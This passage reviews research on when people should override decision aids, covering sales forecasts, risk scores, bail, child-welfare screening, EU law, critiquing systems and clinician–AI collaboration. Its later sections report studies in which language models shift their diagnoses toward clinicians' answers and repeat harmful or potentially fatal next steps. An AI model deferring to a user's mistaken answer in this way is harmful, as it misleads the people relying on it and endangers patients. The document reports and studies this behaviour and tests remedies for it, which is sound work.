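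| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Right direction, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 4,013 | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 55% / 74% |
| Manufacturers, down | 3,392 | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 63% / 79% |
| Retailer, up | 3,049 | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 36% / 61% |
| Retailer, down | 2,409 | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 77% / 82% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast slightly, sales went the way they expected only 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The size of an adjustment probably reflects how good the planner's information was. For example, a planner will cut a forecast sharply after learning that a big customer has cancelled, but will raise it only slightly on a feeling that the number looks low.

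The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean. A minority of them must have gone badly wrong, but percentage error also exaggerates the harm. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100 percent of actual sales, while a forecast of 50 for a product that sells 10 misses by 400 percent. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, advise against using percentage errors for this kind of data, partly because low sales figures distort them. Upward adjustments still look worse than downward ones when the mean is set aside, because they went in the wrong direction more often and doubled the retailer's median error.

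At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate than both the software and the planners, even where the planners' cuts had greatly improved on the software. An override can therefore pass the break-even test because the aid is poor, and in that case replacing the aid might do more good than adjusting it.

Better forecasting software leaves planners less to correct. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied 30 million AI-generated forecasts for individual products, shops and days at a large European retailer. On average, planners' adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate. Planners often raised forecasts by a large amount, and these increases were often inaccurate. Large cuts were more accurate but rarer.

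Whether human intervention helps also depends on the conditions, though studies disagree about which ones favor people. In a retail field experiment, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that intervention helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. But a 1992 study by Sanders and Ritzman, reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024), found that experienced warehouse planners beat a statistical method on highly variable products and only matched it on stable ones. Variable sales may give planners more chances to use what they know, but they also contain more random movement that planners can mistake for a pattern.

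### Overrides of criminal risk scores

Probation and prison services score people on how likely they are to reoffend, and many let staff change the resulting risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers 40,539 people assessed with an instrument used in Ontario. Staff overrode the score in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

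Other studies mostly report similar results. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) brought together 21 studies of eight instruments. It measures accuracy as the probability that an instrument ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Where staff had changed a person's risk level, this probability was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. The overrides removed almost half of the instruments' advantage over chance in those cases. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* studied 259,571 people under supervision in the US federal system and found that overrides did not improve prediction.

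These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to the staff. Someone moved to a higher level usually gets closer supervision, and if this prevents a new offense, the override will look like a mistake. Officers may also raise the level of a person who is unlikely to reoffend but could do terrible harm. Comparisons with an instrument that predicts any reoffending don't account for how serious that harm could be.

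Bail decisions allow a cleaner test because the law gives judges a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an American city where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or another arrest. An algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention.

The defendants a strict judge releases will commit less misconduct in total than those the algorithm releases, simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70 percent with the lowest scores. They had to estimate this because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done.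 Since the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could extrapolate from judges who released many defendants with a given score to what would happen if judges released all of them.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. For nearly 70 percent of the judges, overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm, so banning overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

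### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the child will be the subject of another report or will go into care outside the home. The highest scores for going into care trigger a "mandatory" flag, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

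A software fault fed some wrong data into the tool, so it displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and examined the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

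Workers found it harder to resist a score that was too high. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower figure as a sign that workers were correcting the tool. In a reanalysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a hint that mistaken flags still led workers to investigate families unnecessarily, but only 41 reports were wrongly flagged.

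The workers heard the call, they could look up the correct records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. They may often have corrected a score without realizing it was wrong, by judging the case on everything they knew. Fogliato and colleagues could also partly predict the size of the error from the case's other features, so the families whose scores were too low may have been more worrying in ways that no version of the score captured.

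The study is good evidence that experienced staff don't follow a faulty score blindly. It doesn't fully test whether their overrides corrected more errors than they introduced, because nobody investigated the reports that workers dismissed. We therefore don't know how many of those children were at risk. Most of the scoring errors were also fairly small, with only 10 percent of the scores off by more than five points.

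Overrides can also serve aims other than accuracy, such as reducing racial disparities. Workers investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent.

### Why the results differ

The cases differ most clearly in what people knew that the aid didn't. The hotline workers knew what was said in the call and had the correct records. In a study by Edmundson and colleagues, described by Feddersen, people who knew the particular product made the most useful forecasts, while general knowledge of the industry brought no significant gain. Information the aid lacks can also mislead people. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but differed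 in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release.

A fact like Meehl's broken leg justifies an override only if the aid doesn't already use it. A planner who raises a forecast because of a promotion the software has already accounted for will count the promotion twice.

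The planners in the four companies seem to have learned little from feedback about which of their overrides worked. At the manufacturers, 32 percent of all adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with 33 percent of those made just after a wrong one. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making harmful adjustments even though the screen showed that these were costing them money.

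Part of the difficulty is how much there is to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyze a person who has to work out, from experience, what to do at each combination of her own confidence and the AI's. With *H* levels of her confidence and *B* levels of the AI's, the loss she suffers while learning over *T* cases can grow at least as fast as

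√(H × B × T)

If a decision-maker has five levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 50 combinations, and someone who sees 100 cases a year would see each combination about twice. Learning what to decide is much easier if her confidence and the AI's are aligned, meaning that the event never becomes less likely as both rise. She then needs to learn only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of her own. The analysis assumes that she finds out the truth after every case, which a bail judge never does for the people she detains.

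Incentives can change how often people follow an aid without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows one has less to fear if the defendant offends.

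Upward changes deserve the most distrust in both sales forecasting and risk assessment, because sales planners lean toward optimism and risk assessors toward caution. After an upward adjustment, 66 percent of the manufacturers' forecasts and 83 percent of the retailer's were too high. Some planners may inflate forecasts on purpose to avoid running out of stock, but it would be better to add a safety margin when ordering. Risk assessors' overrides almost always raise the rating, probably because people will blame them for an offender they rated too low and will seldom notice one they rated too high.

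### Control makes people accept an aid

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly would change this. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardized test and earned more for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. Just under half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70 percent chose it when they could adjust them by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentile points, and the size of the limit made almost no difference.

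Participants who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, but this doesn't show that their adjustments improved its forecasts. Suppose the model's forecasts are off by 10 points on average, people's own forecasts by 20, and adjusted forecasts by 12. If 40 percent of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 16 points. If 70 percent use an adjustable model, it falls to 14.4. The adjustments make the model's forecasts less accurate, but the group does better because more people use the model. An employer who can require staff to use the model doesn't get this benefit and would do best to forbid adjustments, unless the staff have information that the model lacks. A tight limit on adjustments is a sensible compromise, because an adjustment of at most 2 points can't add more than 2 points to any error.

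In an earlier forecasting experiment by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), control raised people's satisfaction but not their overall performance. More control doesn't always increase satisfaction, either. Feddersen had online participants adjust forecasts of real Walmart sales using one of three designs. The first showed only the forecast. The second also showed its parts, such as the trend, the weekly and yearly cycles and special events, and this reduced harmful adjustments. The third let participants change each part separately, and their adjustments varied widely and did the most damage overall. Participants were most satisfied with the first design, and their answers suggested that the parts could overwhelm people without training.

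### Telling the aid what it doesn't know

Someone who adjusts an aid's answer has to judge what her extra information is worth and combine it with everything the aid already used. People are bad at combining the two. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) had people predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they knew something it didn't. This raised their errors by 20 to 61 percent.

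Suppose an algorithm predicts that a café will sell 100 lunches a day. The owner tends to guess too low and would say 80 on an ordinary day. On Tuesday nothing special happens and the café sells 100. On Wednesday it sells 140, including 40 to a coach party whose booking wasn't in the algorithm's data.

| Day | Algorithm | Owner's own guess | Average of the two | Algorithm plus the booking | Actual |
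|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Wednesday | 100 | 120 | 110 | 140 | 140 |

By averaging, she makes a good forecast worse on Tuesday and accounts for only a quarter of the booking on Wednesday. She would do better to adjust only for what the algorithm is missing. In further experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues cut errors by 25 percent by showing people which facts the algorithm used. A design that steered people toward adjusting only for private information cut errors by 34 percent.

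A person's knowledge can also be an input to the algorithm. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared asking people for their own forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it lacked. Using answers to the second question led to more accurate predictions, because people add random errors when they reprocess facts that the algorithm has already handled. The algorithm can also learn from past cases how much weight to give such answers, and shrink the adjustments of a person who habitually overreacts.

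Where nobody can say what the aid is missing, a fixed average of two independent forecasts is often a good choice. If the errors of the aid and the person are unbiased and unrelated, with standard deviations *s* and *t*, the error of a simple average has a standard deviation of

½ × √(s² + t²)

Averaging the answers of an aid with *s* = 10 and a person with *t* = 15 gives an error of 9.0, lower than either alone. The average is more accurate than the aid alone as long as *t* is less than about 1.7 times *s*. In five companies that Blattberg and Hoch studied in 1990, combining managers' forecasts with a model's improved accuracy, and the managers' judgment accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the model couldn't explain. *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, from the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, recommends averaging the two forecasts and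 advises planners who do adjust to record whether their adjustments were too large or too small.

Averaging a person's forecast with the aid's works because software applies the same weight every time and the person forecasts without seeing the aid's number. Once she has seen it, her errors are no longer independent of the aid's.

### Combinations of people and AI in general

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content.

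The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the break-even test. People who are good at a task can probably tell more easily which of the AI's answers are wrong, and when the AI is rarely wrong, they have few errors to find and many right answers they could change to wrong ones. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so it is probably now more common for the AI to be better than the person, though people may still have information that even a much better model never receives.

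The average also depends on what doctors using the aid are compared with. A hospital deciding whether to buy an aid for its doctors needs to know whether they do better with it than without it, and they usually do. If the hospital could let the aid decide by itself, it needs to know whether the doctors improve on the aid's decisions.

Researchers have had mixed success in teaching people when to follow an AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The designs they tested, such as explanations, helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, who have the least information that the AI lacks, so the results may understate what experts can do.

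### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

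These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively.

Article 14 requires that people can override a system, but not that their overrides make its decisions more accurate. A court could comply even if all its judges were like the 90 percent in the bail study, whose overrides did not improve accuracy. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organization could check their competence by recording the system's original output, each override and the outcome, then comparing how often the person and the system were right in the overridden cases.

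## Does it help to solve the problem first and let the aid evaluate the answer?

Solving the problem first can protect people from an aid's mistakes, but it can also make them less willing to accept its corrections. In experiments, blood-bank technologists who analyzed each case themselves while a program checked their work misdiagnosed far fewer cases than technologists who had no program. Language models are less reliable checkers because their answers tend to move toward whatever answer the user shows them.

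### How a critiquing system works

A critiquing system, or critic, takes the user's full or partial solution and a description of the problem, and returns comments on the solution. In a typical design described in *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), the program compares the user's solution with its own knowledge, ignores differences too small to matter, and turns the rest into comments about errors, omissions or alternatives. If it finds no fault, the user carries on.

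A comparative critic solves the problem itself and reports where the user's solution differs from its own. An analytical critic checks the user's solution against a set of rules, and doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. For example, JANUS, an analytical critic for kitchen design, had rules that identified undesirable arrangements of kitchen units, but they did not cover every fault a kitchen can have.

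Suppose two anesthetic plans are equally safe. If a doctor proposes one and a comparative critic has selected the other, it will flag her plan, and over time she may start to plan the way it does. An analytical critic accepts both plans if both satisfy its rules. But a user could easily mistake the absence of criticism for approval, when it means only that the critic found none of the faults it checks for.

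*Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) traces critiquing to medical programs of the 1980s. One, HELP, monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when a patient's condition made a treatment unsafe. Perry Miller's 1986 book on critiquing made the approach widely known. ATTENDING, a comparative critic from the same period, broke an anesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals and evaluated each. By 1991, Van der Lei had shown that a program could produce useful critiques from existing medical records alone.

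Hagglund warns that a critic is usually harder to build than an ordinary expert system, because it has to respond to many different ways of handling a problem. But a critic can be useful even when its knowledge base is incomplete. A program that only has data on harmful drug interactions can flag a dangerous combination in a doctor's prescription, even though it can't choose a treatment.

### The blood-bank experiments

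A patient's blood may contain antibodies that would attack donated red cells, so a technologist has to identify them before a transfusion. She mixes the patient's plasma with samples of red cells whose antigens she knows, to see which react. If a sample carries the antigen K but doesn't react, she can usually rule out the antibody against K. This rule can fail when an antibody is too weak to cause a visible reaction.

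Suppose a program applies this rule without exceptions, and the patient has a weak antibody against K. If the program rules out antibodies for the technologist, it removes the correct answer from her list, and she may never reconsider it. If the program instead critiques her work, she rules out antibodies herself and may keep that antibody on the list because she suspects a weak reaction. The program then wrongly flags this as an error, but she can compare the flag with her own reasoning.

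*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996, reissued online in 2020), reports a pilot study of 32 certified technologists, who made 29 percent more errors when the program completed parts of the analysis on request than when it critiqued their own analysis. The pilot compared the two designs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no program.

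A second experiment compared the critic with no decision support. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) report that technologists who used the critic had a much lower misdiagnosis rate across four cases than those without it (p < 0.000005). In the full evaluation, published in 1999, the critic's users made no misdiagnoses in three of the four cases.

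The remaining case was not fully covered by the program's knowledge. The critic's users did somewhat better than the others on this case too, but the researchers describe this only as a trend. It is reasonable to conclude that the critic did no obvious harm here, but not that it helped. One case also can't show how technologists would cope with the many other ways a program's knowledge can be incomplete.

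Guerlain and colleagues contrasted this result with partly automated aids, whose users often fail to recover from the program's faulty reasoning. The flight planner's poor eastern route is an example. They attributed the difference to the technologist carrying out the analysis herself, which gives her a basis for judging the computer's comments and lets the computer check her reasoning for slips.

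The two experiments support different parts of this explanation. Technologists without the program also did all the work themselves, so their higher error rate shows the value of the program's checking. Both groups in the pilot had the program's knowledge available, so the difference between them shows the value of users doing the work themselves.

Critiquing may also help people keep or gain the skill to judge an aid, which Woods feared they would lose. The researchers turned the antibody program into a tutor for students. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor*, which the journal put online in 2020, reports that 15 students went from 0 percent correct on a test case before the lessons to 87 percent afterwards. An instructor used the program to teach them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the software alone.

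### Why the checker has to make different mistakes

Two judgments can correct each other only where one of them is right. Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 1,000 patients has a certain disease and gets 200 wrong. A model makes the same decisions and gets 100 wrong. The doctor looks again whenever the two disagree.

| Relation between their errors | Both wrong | Doctor's errors that the model contradicts | Disagreements | Share wrong when they agree |
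|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 20 | 180 of 200 | 260 | 2.7% |
| Partly shared (correlation 0.5) | 80 | 120 of 200 | 140 | 9.3% |
| Model copies the doctor | 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 | 20% |

The model is equally accurate in the first two rows, so testing it alone would not distinguish them. But it is a much more useful check on this doctor in the first row. If she settled every disagreement correctly, her final decisions would be 98 percent accurate in the first row and 92 percent in the second. In the third row, she learns nothing from the model's agreement and would be wrong about 20 percent of patients with or without it.

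If *p* and *q* are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Errors can be correlated because some cases mislead everyone, for example when a test result is wrong, or because one party may have seen the other's answer. Working separately removes only the second cause, so a doctor and a model that never communicate will still usually share more errors than the first row assumes.

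### Deciding before the aid shows its answer

Designers can protect the user's independence by making her commit to a provisional answer before she sees the aid's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before they can rely on an AI. Other forms delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice if they decided first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues review this and related work in *Who Goes First?* (2022). They report that cognitive forcing tended to improve performance and reduce reliance on the AI, but people took longer. The evidence on deciding first was mixed. Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues found no difference. These studies all used laypeople.

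Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, while the other entered a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's answers.

The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They also found the AI less useful and spent about as much time on the task as the other group.

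The radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once followed it more often. This helped them only marginally because, although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, they also accepted more of its mistakes. The AI's early answers had little influence on how they judged findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal. The researchers chose X-rays that experts disagreed about, so the order may matter less for clearer images.

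A more worrying result for working first is that radiologists who had already decided were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The doctor in the example above benefits from an independent model only if she takes another look when they disagree. These radiologists had formed independent judgments but made little use of the disagreements.

Tim Miller proposed a more radical design, the hypothesis-driven aid, which gives no recommendation but helps users explore the evidence and its uncertainties while they reach their own conclusion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared such an aid with several that gave recommendations, and with no AI, in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. The AI's recommendations were right 70 percent of the time.

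Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion *c* from signal detection theory, which is zero if a person leans neither way and positive if she leans toward "absent". Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who received a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation, and 0.09 lower for those who used the hypothesis-driven aid, though chance could explain this last difference.

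Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it. An investigator whose criterion falls will accuse more innocent people even if she makes the same number of errors in total. Knowledge of the task helped people tell real themes from false ones but did not change their criterion.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on where people start. The baseline criterion in the experiment was 1.16, so participants leaned strongly toward "absent". The recommendations moved them closer to zero, which would be the best criterion if themes were present in half of the puzzles and both kinds of error were equally bad. The criterion differed by only 0.10 between the plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven aid. With standard errors of about 0.06, this is weak evidence that the two designs have different effects.

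### A language model as first or second opinion

Doctors can now ask a language model both to give its own diagnosis and to critique theirs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

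In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors gave the case to the model and saw its analysis before completing their own. In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors first wrote down their answers, using ordinary resources such as medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model and decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the model could produce a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and differed, and the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

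| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the model's second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with the model's first opinion | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher with the model than doctors did with ordinary resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and so could the model's lead over the doctors. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (p = 0.026).

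The 75 percent comes from the second-opinion group's own answers before they consulted the model. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of this group's later improvement could have come from taking a second look at the case. The improvement was still large. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the group consulted the model.

These doctors revised their answers more readily than the veterinary radiologists. Fourteen of the 43 never discussed the case with the model beyond the required steps, but all 14 changed something. The table of arguments may have helped by giving the doctors reasons to compare, while the radiologists saw only whether the AI had detected a finding and its confidence level. This is only one possible explanation, because the tasks and participants also differed.

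Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found no significant benefit. That comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one. In the earlier trial, 32 percent of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one, and this difference could explain some of the improvement.

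The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers when it made its own analysis. They also examined how far its answers depended on the doctor's. In 29 cases from each group, they counted how often the model's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3 percent of first-opinion cases and 48 percent of second-opinion cases. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 percent.

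The researchers looked for this effect only after the trial, and the sample was small, but a difference between 1 case in 29 and 14 in 29 is very unlikely to be chance. The second-opinion doctors worked first, which kept their answers independent of the model's, but they then showed the model their answers, which made its answers less independent of theirs.

### How far a model moves toward the user's answer

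An older critic could be wrong, but it applied the same rules whatever the user believed. The user's solution can affect a language model's answer because it is part of the model's input. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each configuration answered every case 20 times.

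The researchers first gave each model only the case. They then gave it the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and told it to do its own analysis. The models named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8 percent of answers without the expert's list and in 93.5 percent with it. When the researchers used doctors' answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues, that share rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent for GPT-4o.

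Giving the models an expert's list, which always contained the correct diagnosis, made them 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include that diagnosis in their own list. A misleading list that left it out made them 5.4 points less likely to include it. The misleading list lowered GPT-4o's rate of including the correct diagnosis by 29.8 points but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's.

The model gains more accuracy from a list that includes the right diagnosis than it loses from one that omits it, but the gain is less useful to the doctor. She learns little when the model repeats a diagnosis she has already listed, and she most needs an independent check when her list lacks the right one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 found the correct diagnosis in 75.5 percent of answers when it worked alone and in 65.1 percent after seeing a misleading list, a loss of about one in seven of the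 correct diagnoses it could have supplied.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. The misleading clinician recommended plausible but harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by how badly they could hurt a patient. Across 20 answers, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11 percent.

Doctors may also argue with a model after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues tested this by arguing for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect diagnosis when it was right.

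| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | about 4 |

The ratio shows how much a user learns when the model switches to the user's answer. GPT-4o switched to the doctor's diagnosis almost every time, so a switch was no evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched less often, and it was about four times as likely to switch when the doctor was right as when the doctor was wrong. But it also kept its wrong diagnosis in about three-quarters of the cases where the doctor offered the correct one, so a doctor who dropped every diagnosis the model didn't accept would often give up a correct answer.

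Giving reasons affected models differently. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 46 percent of the time when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong one, and 17 percent of the time when the doctor asserted it without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning the correct diagnosis 43 percent of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 74 percent of the time when the doctor gave none. Users therefore can't rely on one style of discussion to get an independent check from every model.

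### Ways to keep the model's judgment independent

Telling a model to ignore the user's answer is evidently not enough, because the models in both studies had instructions to work independently. Lopez and colleagues tested several other remedies.

One approach was to present the clinician's view as uncertain. In tests with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, or did both. In general, this restored the correct diagnoses the models had lost after seeing a misleading list, and the models still benefited from an expert's list.

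The uncertainty statements also made the models less likely to repeat harmful advice consistently. The share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in more than half of a model's answers fell from 24.2 to 1.2 percent. The most dangerous steps were harder to remove. Without a remedy, GPT-5 repeated 41 percent of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 answers. With the remedies, the figure ranged from 37 to 52 percent, so one of them increased it.

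A second remedy was to ask a model the same question many times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of its answers. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had recommended.

These figures overstate the benefit of voting for someone who normally reads one answer, because the 32.1 percent counts every step that appeared at least once in 20 answers. Suppose one harmful suggestion appears in 10 percent of a model's answers and another in 60 percent. A majority vote over 20 answers would almost never include the first, but would include the second about 76 percent of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional bad advice but can make common bad advice more likely to reach the user.

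Reasoning more before answering helped some model families. With more reasoning, GPT-5's drop after a misleading list shrank from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement.

The simplest protection is to have the model answer before it sees the user's solution. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily, but they did not test it as a way of working with doctors. It does ensure that the model's first answer isn't copied from the user's. The risk is that the doctor reads the model's answer before forming her own and no longer judges independently.

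Software could keep the doctor and the model from influencing each other by sending the model only the case while the doctor works on it herself, then showing both answers together. Neither study tested this arrangement. A model that then compares the two answers could again drift toward the doctor's, so the software should keep the model's original answer on the screen, unchanged.

### What working first costs

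How much time this adds depends on the task. The veterinary radiologists who decided first took no longer overall, probably because they had to examine the same X-rays either way. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 68 percent longer per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven aid than with a plain recommendation (48.5 seconds versus 28.9), with no significant gain in accuracy.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, second-opinion doctors averaged 688 seconds per case and first-opinion doctors 631, a difference that could be due to chance. But six of the second-opinion doctors had not always followed the instructions, for example by pasting in only the case. Without those six, the second-opinion average was 723 seconds, about 15 percent longer than the first-opinion average. An extra minute and a half may be worthwhile for a hospital when a patient is puzzling, but not for every routine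 patient.

People can also become attached to their first idea. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on sunk costs and confirmation bias suggesting that people find it hard to reverse a decision. The weaker final diagnoses in the second-opinion group fit this explanation, though the model's drift toward those doctors' answers could have produced the same result. As with overrides, this attachment does the most harm when the aid is much better than its user.

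Asking for a critique earlier may reduce this attachment. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes a study of design software whose critic commented only when users asked it to. Users often waited until they thought the design was finished, and by then the faults took too much work to repair. A critic that comments on partial solutions can catch a mistake before the user has built on it, but it has to interrupt more often.
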